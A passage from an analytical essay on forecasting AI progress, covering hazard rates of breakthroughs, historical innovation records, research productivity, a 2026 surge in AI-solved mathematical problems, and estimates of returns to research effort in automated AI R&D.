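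For AI, suppose that half of all periods between transitions have a hazard of 0.5 a year and the other half 0.05. The average hazard at the start of a period is 0.275. If nothing has arrived after two years it is 0.18, after five years 0.09, and after ten years 0.055. A forecaster who pooled many such periods would find that the hazard falls with time since the last transition, which statisticians call negative duration dependence, even though the hazard within each period is constant.

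Hidden differences between periods could also conceal the rising hazard that Astral Codex Ten expects during a wait. If both hazards in the example rose by 10% a year, the average hazard would still fall at first, because the early end of fertile periods would lower it by more than the yearly rise would increase it.

A forecaster who only wants the chance of an arrival next year, and doesn't know which kind of period this is, should use the falling average, for the same reason that Lindy's law follows from an unknown hazard. But a forecaster who wants to know what more spending would achieve needs the hazards of the individual periods. If several fertile periods happened to come late in the record, the hazard would also seem to be rising, and the forecaster might credit research budgets with what was really luck.

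Vaupel and Yashin apply the idea to oil. Over a century, geologists had to spend more and more to find the same amount of oil, although they were not becoming less competent. The biggest and easiest fields tend to be found first. Rising difficulty in AI could likewise come from hidden differences, but among ideas instead of periods.

Statistical corrections exist, but they need assumptions or a lot of data. Economists studying unemployment used to assume a particular distribution for the hidden differences between workers. Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, found that the results were very sensitive to that choice and developed a method that estimates the distribution from the data. Simulations in *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* show that when the shape of the hazard is also unknown,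 a flexible correction like this can overshoot and make a constant hazard appear to rise.

Comparisons between people, or changes in their circumstances over time, can help to separate the explanations, as Heckman and Taber (1994) show in *Econometric Mixture Models and More General Models for Unobservables in Duration Analysis*. They also give a case where a model that is identifiable in theory cannot be consistently estimated. A study of unemployment may follow thousands of workers, some of whom lose several jobs, while the history of AI provides only one wait for each period.

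### What could break the tie

A forecaster needs cases where effort changed but difficulty didn't. The obvious candidates are the AI winters, when funding collapsed. *AI winter* dates the two main ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Funding cuts don't erase a field's knowledge, so A stays the same while E drops.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would be weak, because the winters lasted only about 12 years in total. If the normal hazard was 0.1 a year and funding cuts halved research effort, the chance of no transition in 12 years would be 55% if a is 1 and 30% if a is 0. Seeing no transitions during the winters would therefore favour a = 1 over a = 0 by less than 2 to 1. Alexander's list has no entries in either winter, but it also has none in the other years between 1967 and 2010.

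The AI winters were also not random. British funding fell after the Lighthill report of 1973, and the American defence research agency DARPA had grown frustrated with a speech-recognition programme before its cutbacks. If funders withdrew because the field was making little progress, a low hazard caused the low effort, and comparing winters with other years would overstate how much research raises the hazard. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) also describes a shift from basic to applied work in the field, so the search for new methods may not have shrunk in proportion to total funding. A funding cut caused by something outside AI, such as a war or a banking crisis, would be a better test.

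Subfields can also be compared, because effort in computer vision, for example, may grow faster than effort in programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, while both get harder. *Estimating Idea Production* compares these two subfields with reinforcement learning and linear programming. Because it has only one long-run growth figure for each, the intervals are very wide. The 90% interval for *a* in computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6.0.

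Adding more subfields would help less than lengthening a single record, because evidence of a trend grows with the cube of a record's length. Ten subfields with three transitions each contain about as much evidence of a rising hazard as one record of six or seven transitions, assuming that the starting rates are known and the subfields are independent.

Transitions in different subfields of AI aren't independent. Ho and Whitfill point out that Transformers use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past layers of a network, and that this idea draws heavily on computer vision. Counting only papers on language models therefore leaves out some of the research that improved them, but adding all papers on vision would include much that had nothing to do with language. Deep learning spread across many subfields within a few years, and counting its arrival separately in each would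 turn one transition into several without adding much evidence.

Counting smaller events produces far more data. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) counts new records in nine systems as the number of attempts increases. In all nine, the count grows faster than the logarithmic growth that Kortum's fixed pool implies, but slower than the linear growth that would result if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. Lists of AI's drivers are all too short to show such a pattern.

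The chess program Stockfish is the clearest case in software. *Estimating Idea Production* uses 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and measures effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. Effort and efficiency were much less correlated than in the American productivity data. The paper estimates a at 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and β at 0.48 (standard error 0.07). These data separate the two parameters, though reverse causation remains a problem.

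However, small improvements may follow different rules from new drivers. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and efficiency jumped. When *Estimating Idea Production* tested its models by fitting them to the first 80% of the data, it deliberately kept this jump in the fitted part. Without it, the fitted models would have given large jumps almost no probability. The data included hundreds of small steps, enough for precise estimates of small steps, but nearly all the information about large jumps came from this one event.

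Small events are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, sorted into 372 families of related results, and three were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error. Li and colleagues, who describe the release, note that the observer in their test sees every effective idea, while real observers see papers, experiments and model releases. That month's output could be counted as 719 ideas, 372 or far fewer, so a change in the counting rule could look like a change in the hazard rate.

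Experiments could remove reverse causation. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they innovate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as future work both field experiments inside frontier laboratories and measuring returns when effort and technology are not growing together.

Such experiments would be expensive, since checking that an innovation works at the frontier takes as much computing power as a frontier training run. They would also be very unlikely to observe a transition. If the whole field has a hazard of 0.2 a year and a trial covers 5% of its effort, the trial would produce about one new driver a century on average. It would have to measure smaller improvements instead, and a forecaster would have to assume that the rate of new drivers depends on effort in the same way.

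## Longer records of innovation outside AI

AI has had too few transitions for anyone to tell whether its hazard rate is rising or falling. Industry as a whole has a longer record. Economists have dated more than 200 major innovations from 1764 to 1976, mostly while arguing about "long waves", swings in economic activity that last roughly fifty years and that some of them thought were caused by clusters of innovations. Whether or not long waves exist, the dates show how often major innovations arrived and whether the rate kept up with the growth of research.

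### How the lists were made

Nobody has an objective test for what counts as a major innovation, so the compilers mostly relied on expert opinion. Silverberg describes the disputes that followed. Gerhard Mensch, who claimed in 1975 that economic slumps trigger innovation, took data from a 1958 book of case studies. Critics replied that the book was never meant to be a representative sample, and that it dealt more with inventions than with innovations, the first commercial uses of inventions. The difference matters because Mensch had found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations, so dating everything by invention would have shown less clustering.

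*Breaking the waves* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2003) merges two earlier lists of innovations, one by Haustein and Neuwirth and one by van Duijn. It counts an innovation on both lists once and uses the earlier date if the two differ. Alfred Kleinknecht had counted an innovation once for every list that included it. His method gives more weight to the innovations experts agree on, but it also makes one event look like a cluster of two or three.

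The merged list gives every innovation the same weight, although some changed the economy far more than others. It probably also has too few entries from its final years, because compilers had less time to recognise which of those innovations were important. Lists of AI breakthroughs have the same weaknesses, but the merged list has over 200 events, so a single doubtful entry makes little difference.

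### Trend, clusters and cycles

Even if innovations arrive independently, some decades will have many and others few. Silverberg and Doris Lehnert (1993) pointed out that earlier researchers had not compared the record with a Poisson process, which independent arrivals would produce. Some had divided history at the dates of supposed long waves and compared the number of innovations in each period. This can simply pick out random runs of busy and quiet years.

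Silverberg and Lehnert found that the arrival rate of innovations grew exponentially, by 0.5% to 1% a year depending on the list, doubling every 70 to 140 years. After they removed this trend, the yearly counts were still overdispersed, meaning they varied more than they would under a Poisson process.

Silverberg and Verspagen then compared two kinds of model. In a Poisson model, the variance of the yearly count equals its mean. In a negative binomial model, the underlying rate also varies at random from year to year. If the rate averages two innovations a year, for example, the variance of the count is 2 when the rate is constant and 3 when it varies with a standard deviation of 1. A negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted the data significantly better than a Poisson model with either the same trend or a more complicated one.

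Major innovations cluster, but apparently at random. Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular interval between clusters, and a year with many innovations did not make another such year more likely. They conclude that supporters of innovation-driven long waves "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

Random clustering would make AI harder to forecast. The Poisson intervals for AI's mean wait already ran from about 2 to 58 years on one list, and they are too narrow if AI's transitions are overdispersed. Overdispersion may be especially strong for new drivers, since Silverberg notes that patent counts are fairly smooth while counts of radical innovations jump around.

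De Groot and Franses (2005) used the same merged list in *Cycles in basic innovations* but reached a different conclusion about cycles. They fitted a Poisson model with a steady trend and one cycle, trying 66 cycle lengths. The best fits were near 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, so they put all five cycles into a single model. Its estimated trend was 1.05% a year, close to the top of Silverberg and Lehnert's range. The cycles of 5, 24 and 61 years were statistically significant, but those of 13 years (p = 0.11) and 34 years (p = 0.34) were not. They nevertheless concluded that the data contain all five cycles.

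Since both teams used the same dates, the disagreement comes from their methods. Anyone who tests 66 cycle lengths will find some that look significant by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 66, and only the 61-year cycle (p = 0.0001) passes this stricter test. Even that p-value is too low, because it comes from a Poisson model that doesn't allow for random clustering.

A 61-year cycle also repeats only three and a half times in 213 years. Its last low point is in 1971, and the 24-year and 34-year cycles reach theirs within a year of it. These low points come just before the list ends, where missing entries would make innovation seem to decline. Silverberg and Verspagen's conclusion is better supported. A forecaster who trusted the 61-year cycle would expect the next low point in about 2032.

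Even so, a lack of cycles in industry doesn't rule out regular waits in AI, because the list combines innovations from many fields. If each field had a major innovation exactly every 40 years, but in different years from the other fields, the combined dates would still look much like a Poisson process.

### Innovations per researcher

Research effort grew much faster than the arrival rate of major innovations. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, published 2020), the main source on this, estimates that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. If that rate held from 1930 to 1976, where the innovation list ends, effort rose about sevenfold. Over the same years, growth of 0.5% to 1.05% a year would have raised the arrival rate of major innovations by only 26% to 62%.

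The hazard per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 4 to 6, halving about every 20 years. The total hazard rose slowly, and each doubling of research effort came with only 8% to 18% more major innovations a year.

That is a net effect, not the effort elasticity, *a*. If *a* was 1, rising difficulty offset between three quarters and nine tenths of the growth in effort. If *a* was 0.2, difficulty may not have risen at all. If the same net effect held in AI and research effort grew by 30% a year, the hazard of a new driver would double every 10 to 20 years.

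The comparison is rough because the innovations came from many countries while the research figures are American, and because the trend over two centuries may not describe the last 46 years of the list. Historians may also raise their standards when they have more innovations to choose from. If they tend to name about as many "basic" innovations for every decade, the list will show slow growth regardless of how fast innovation actually grew.

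### Chips, crops and medicines

Bloom and colleagues measure progress within particular technologies instead of using lists of breakthroughs. For each technology, they divide its yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers working on it and call the result research productivity. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so spending on equipment counts as the number of researchers the money could have hired.

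The main example Bloom and colleagues use is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. They measured research effort by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, which grew 18-fold by 2014. Since the growth rate of chip density stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other choices of which spending to include give factors of 8 to 26, and counting Intel alone gives 347. The Intel figure is misleading, though, because the company accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

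The table includes some of their other cases. The last column is the difficulty exponent, β, which they calculate assuming *a* is 1. The ranges for corn and cotton come from two measures of crop research.

| | Period | Research productivity, change per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
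| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Cancer survival, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | not calculated |
| Sales of 469 US companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell in nearly every case, but not always steadily. In cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s. Then the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each published trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some fields ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. If AI research is still at the early stage, a forecast based on its past record would put the next driver too early.

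Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density made new ideas only slightly harder to find, but companies expanded research so much that density doubled more than 20 times. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore result from rapid progress as well as from a field running out of ideas.

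### Why the total can hold steady

The total hazard falls only if the hazard per researcher shrinks faster than the number of researchers grows. In chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while the hazard per researcher fell 18-fold, so the total hazard did not change. If the number of researchers in a field grows by 30% a year and the hazard per researcher falls by 10% a year, the total hazard rises by 17% a year.

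Progress would also have continued if the chip industry had kept its research at the 1971 level. With β at 0.2, density would still have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with the actual three millionfold or so. Growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year, so that density doubled every eight years instead of every two.

Some of the fall in output per researcher may also come from duplicated work rather than from ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues repeat their analysis with an effort elasticity of 0.75, which reduces the measured decline in research productivity for chips from 18-fold to about 9-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the decline would be about 4-fold. They argue that their spending data already account for one form of diminishing returns, because less talented researchers earn less.

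Critics have objected to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a fixed number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. In absolute terms, each chip researcher added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" A forecaster who only wants to count new drivers of AI progress needs neither the percentage measure nor the absolute one.

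Works in Progress' *scientific slowdown is not inevitable* offers another explanation, that flawed research processes and institutions are holding productivity down. The data can't rule this out, because they look the same whether researchers are working less effectively or the problems are getting harder. If institutions are the cause, AI companies might avoid the problem, or they might develop it as they grow.

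Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity across the whole economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of that comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, since productivity growth fell by less than half. The economy-wide figures count new technologies as well as improvements to old ones. Bloom and colleagues use them to answer the objection that every technology may run into diminishing returns while growth continues because inventors keep starting new ones, as electric power followed steam. If that were so, falling research productivity within individual technologies would be irrelevant to new drivers.

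This answer is only partly convincing, because economic growth is a late and indirect measure of new technologies. Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later but had almost no relation to growth at the time. A constant delay would not remove a decline this large, but it does make growth figures a poor measure of recent inventions. Growth also depends on both how many new technologies arrive and how much each contributes, so a fall could mean that breakthroughs have become rarer or smaller.

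*Draft for comment*, an essay on how people misread Bloom and colleagues, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. The chip industry, for example, kept up the same pace of progress, though it had to double its research effort about every ten years to do so.

### The surge in solved mathematical problems

Mathematics changed much more suddenly in 2026. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often they are mentioned in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems in the six months to December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

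Binder's rates are hazards per problem. Before 2026, a problem in the top 300 had about a 1% chance of being solved each year.

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Rate per problem | Solved since May 2026 | Rate per problem | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% a year | 5 | 95% a year | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% a year | 4 | 38% a year | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% a year | 23 | 62% a year | 57 times |
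| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% a year | 63 | 60% a year | 47 times |

The older figures agree with the industrial record. Binder's totals imply that mathematicians solved at least 23 top-100 problems in the 17 years to 1991 and at most 31 in the next 34 years. The yearly rate fell by about a third, although the number of mathematicians almost certainly grew. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the totals are only weak evidence of a decline, but they show no sign of a rise.

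Explicit counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI systems didn't achieve the speed-up by picking an easier kind of problem. Ranking by mentions favours problems with recognisable names and can favour those that have long resisted attempts, but a separate count suggests a similar scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release alone included results on 90 of the problems in an AI-compiled top 500.

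The work was also cheap. Binder estimates that a typical solution cost about $110 in computing, based on the nine problems with enough data, and that translating a proof into a form a computer can check cost about $940. The Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, was an exception at $2.7 million. For comparison, Binder estimates that an ordinary mathematics paper takes one person 0.37 years of full-time research.

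### What the surge shows about effort

In the industrial record, effort and difficulty rose together over decades, whereas in mathematics effort jumped within months while the problems stayed the same. The mathematical record is therefore close to a controlled test of the effect of effort. The hazard per problem rose about fiftyfold, so extra effort clearly helps for problems of this kind.

Estimating *a* requires knowing how much effort rose, which nobody has measured. A fiftyfold rise would make *a* equal to 1, a thousandfold rise 0.57, and a ten-thousandfold rise 0.42. Much of the jump also came from greater ability rather than more of the same labour, because the labs' 2026 models could solve problems that earlier models probably could not have solved, however many were run.

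OpenAI's release suggests how a better measurement might work. According to Leech and colleagues, the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372, or 9%. It claims full solutions to 63% of those and special cases of another 27%. Each result took roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failures cost the same, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI could give the same model ten times as much computing for each of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems and count the new solutions. That would show the effect of quantity with ability held fixed.

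The next few months will also show how quickly the easier problems run out. If all the problems were equally hard for AI, the recent rate of about 60% a year would resolve another 53 of the 205 left in Binder's top 300 within six months. If far fewer were resolved without a cut in effort, that would mean the models had already solved the easier ones. But the easier problems could run out without such a slowdown if better models brought harder ones within reach.

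### Searching for a method nobody has named

Extra labour is unusually productive when there is a list of open problems to work on. A company can assign 4,000 problems to 4,000 copies of a model so that no two duplicate each other's work. Copies searching for the next driver of AI progress have no such list. They may all begin with the same few ideas, so the range of ideas they test could grow far less than the number of copies.

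Compiling a list of open problems also involves working out what each problem is and whether someone has already solved it. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom assembled the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved", but some of them had been solved years before and nobody had noticed.

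Success is also easier to recognise in mathematics than in AI research. A computer can check a formal proof, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete one. There is no equivalent check for a new training method, and a small test can understate its value, as it would have for the Transformer.

It is less clear whether AI can invent the kind of method a new driver would need. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, but the technique was already in the literature. Leech and colleagues find something similar in the most famous result of the release, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region mathematicians had never been able to exclude. The proof introduces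 a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

But new combinations of old methods can be important, as the Transformer was. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could do "all sorts of new things" with them. Solving a stated problem and finding a new method also overlap in AI. Researchers developed attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to improve machine translation, a stated problem with measurable results. AI systems could search for better methods in the same way wherever a small experiment gives a reliable score. They would gain much less where a method looks unpromising until someone pays to try it at scale.

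## Measured returns to research effort in AI

Binder could count solved problems because mathematicians had listed them in advance. AI research has no such list, so economists compare how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. This gives an estimate of the returns ratio r, which is near 1 for AI software. That value is awkward because, once AI systems do most of the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

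### Estimating r from growth rates

Let g_A be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort. Effort raises g_A and difficulty lowers it, so g_A itself changes at a proportional rate of a·g_R − β·g_A. If efficiency has been growing steadily, that expression is zero, and

r = a/β = g_A/g_R

Measuring g_R means adding up very different inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses three: human researchers (L), computing power for experiments (E, which in this formula is not total effort), and computing power for running AI systems that do research (K). It weights the growth of each by its share S of research spending:

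g_R = S_L·g_L + S_E·g_E + S_K·g_K

The reasoning is that a company trying to get the most from its budget will shift money between inputs until an extra dollar produces the same progress wherever it is spent. If experiments take 60% of the budget, 1% more computing power for experiments raises total effort by 0.6%. If companies misjudge how much each input helps, the budget shares reflect only what they believe.

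The paper's own example goes as follows.

1. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so g_A is ln(3), or 1.10.
2. Staff at frontier companies grow two- to threefold a year. The paper takes the upper figure, so g_L is also ln(3).
3. Computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which the paper rounds to ln(3).
4. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of spending goes on AI labour. It was probably small in 2024, when the efficiency estimate was made, so the paper leaves it out.
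5. The average of two equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights. So g_R is ln(3), and r is 1.

The missing spending shares don't matter here, but only because the paper has rounded both inputs to the same growth rate.

### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier companies | 2- to 3-fold | 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | since late 2022 |
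| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 3.7-fold | since late 2022 |
| AI chips worldwide, by computing capacity | 3.3-fold | 2026 estimate |
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | since 2010 |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3-fold | 2026 estimate |

The OpenAI rows come from Ho and Whitfill and the rest from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. None of the rows measures research effort directly. Staff counts include salespeople and lawyers. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so their growth is weak evidence of growth in the other 90%, which went to experiments. The growth figures for training runs are also rough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

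No public data series covers total research spending. Such a series would also need to be adjusted for price changes, because the price of computing power falls quickly while researchers' pay does not. Revenue is a poor substitute because investors pay for much of the research.

### Where the figure of 1.386 comes from

Several earlier examples used the values a = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r = 1.386. These are the central estimates in the supplementary materials of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors. Li and colleagues, who take these values from the paper, note that it builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r.

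Ho and Whitfill's main method uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. For language models, they counted papers that the publication database OpenAlex tags with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They counted computer vision papers by that field's own tag, and made a third estimate for reinforcement learning. They then compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Because they had only an average rate of improvement for each field rather than a yearly series, they combined it with deliberately vague prior assumptions to get a distribution for r.

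*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report by 董 on Chan and colleagues' paper, cites central estimates of returns to research effort in three fields, ranging from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is highest for language models, but the uncertainty extends below 1.

Ho and Whitfill trust the ratio between a and β more than their estimate of either one. They call an elasticity above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate either parameter precisely on its own. These are reasons to be wary of any result that depends on a being 1.40.

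Their second method uses OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes computing 59% of the total. Adjusting for equity pay and for staff who don't do research raises this to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill take 67%. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year,

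r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

So the same two researchers get a value above 1 from papers and slightly below 1 from company data. Each method misses part of the effort. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, and OpenAI's figures leave out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower g_R and raise r.

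### What an r near 1 leaves undecided

Efficiency growth is even harder to measure than effort growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table divides each estimate by the growth of inputs, which triple every year. The last column shows what would follow if AI took over all the research, so that effort grew in proportion to A. Every row starts with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and uses a β of 1.01.

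| Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | r | Pace after 15 months of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 0.4 times the starting pace |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, frontier models | 0.83 | 0.7 times |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.00 | unchanged |
| 3.5-fold | all of training | 1.14 | 1.5 times |
| (Chan and colleagues' estimate) | | 1.386 | 10 times |
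| 10-fold | all of training | 2.10 | infinite after 6 months |

At ten times the pace, a year's progress takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues expect progress to reach that pace after roughly a year and a half, close to the 15 months here.

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Much of the gap between it and the other estimates comes from differences in scope. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines threefold yearly gains in pretraining with Anthropic's informal estimate of a further threefold from better methods after pretraining, for a total of ninefold. Staff and computing budgets cover both kinds of work, so dividing pretraining gains alone by a company's whole research effort will understate r. This is a reason to take the lower rows of the table more seriously than the upper ones, although the estimates in the lower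 rows are also less certain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similarly inconclusive result with a different model. In the model, AI can improve by taking over more research tasks or by doing its existing tasks with less computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. Tadepalli finds that the first probably is, while the second is close to the threshold and could fall on either side. The acceleration happens in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

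The infinite value in the last row is an artefact of assuming that improvements feed back instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

### When researchers multiply and computers don't

Since 2022, companies have expanded staff and computing power together, so the data show roughly what happens when both triple, but not what happens when only one grows. Automated research would expand only the workforce if companies could run millions of AI researchers but couldn't build data centres any faster.

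How much extra researchers add to research effort depends on how well they can substitute for experiments. One common assumption is that effort is a product of powers, here computing^0.67 × labour^0.33. Ten times as many researchers with the same computing power then supply only 2.1 times the effort. Ho and Whitfill point out that this assumption cuts the effective value of r to a third, which puts all their estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues' 1.386 would become 0.46. If researchers and experiments were strict complements, like drivers and lorries, the extra researchers would add nothing.

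Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model suggests that the two are substitutes. Their second allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to be close to frontier scale, and it suggests that they are strong complements. With so little data, the result depends on the assumption about scale.

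*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that an easy way to learn more is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers see cases that can't be seen in company totals, such as a team that grew while its computing budget stayed the same.

### AI as research labour

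AI systems already supply some of the research effort. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. At OpenAI, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to Li and colleagues. Technical workers whom METR surveyed thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times.

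None of these figures measures research effort. An agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Weighting by spending suggests a smaller contribution, at least at first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. If AI labour averaged 2.5% of research spending over those six months, a 100-fold increase would add 0.025 × ln(100), or 0.12, to the log growth of effort. Staff and computing power that triple every year add about 0.55 in the same time.

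That calculation measures how much AI labour a company uses but not how good it is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic comparison of the quality of research decisions made by AI and by human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

Better decisions matter because they save computing power, the scarcer input. If they let a company learn as much as before from half as many experiments, a weight of 0.67 on computing power implies that research effort would rise by a factor of 2^0.67, or about 1.6, with no new chips. An AI system that only wrote code faster would not get around the limit on experiments. However, winning 64% of comparisons doesn't show how much computing power the better decisions save.

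Other evidence points to rapidly diminishing returns. METR compared people and agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. Agents found the first improvements more cheaply, but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, on a problem that many people had already worked on. METR's later assessment of Anthropic, as Mowshowitz summarises it, found no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from accelerating further. A company can move its agents to a new problem when they run out of improvements to find on the old one, which may explain the difference.

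*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also calculates how much AI labour would have to contribute for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. It measures capability on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Each additional point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort if r is 1. In that case, the feedback loop between AI capability and research effort sustains itself if each new point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15%.

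Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold productivity gain reported by its staff is accurate, productivity rose by only 9% per point, compounded. The paper predicts that the gain per point will rise as models take on more of the work, and it probably has already.

The paper's other approach is a more demanding test. It multiplies AI labour's share of research spending by a number for how well a smarter model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Older studies put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, so AI labour would have to make up at least half of all research spending for the product to reach 15%.

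Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. These calculations can blur the distinction between those two conclusions.

The doubling also makes the simple formula for r unreliable, because the formula holds only when efficiency grows steadily. Suppose a is 1.40 and β is 1.01, and the growth rate of efficiency doubles smoothly from 1.1 to 2.2 over a year. Dividing average efficiency growth by average effort growth gives 0.97, although the true value is 1.386. So data from a period of acceleration will make r look too low.

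### Smooth curves and rare jumps

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this, because it attributes 72% of the explained gains to the Transformer and another 16% to the Chinchilla rule.

If so, the average growth rate rests on very few events. If jumps arrive as a Poisson process, the standard error of the average, as a fraction of the estimate, is the square root of the sum of the squares of each jump's share of the total logarithmic gain. Shares of 72% and 16% give a standard error of 74% of the estimate. An estimated r of 1 would then have a standard error of 0.74, before counting any error in measuring staff, computing power or efficiency. Because a single event dominates, even that standard error is little more than a guess. More data points along the smooth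 curve wouldn't help, because they would all reflect the effects of the same invention.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with computing power, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain research deserves credit for. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training computing power T as

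C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so C is 5,000. Doubling A doubles C to 10,000. Doubling A again has no effect, because the company lacks the computing power to exploit the better algorithm. If T then doubles, C rises fourfold to 40,000. An economist who assumed that C was A times T would attribute one of those last two doublings to better algorithms, although only T had changed.

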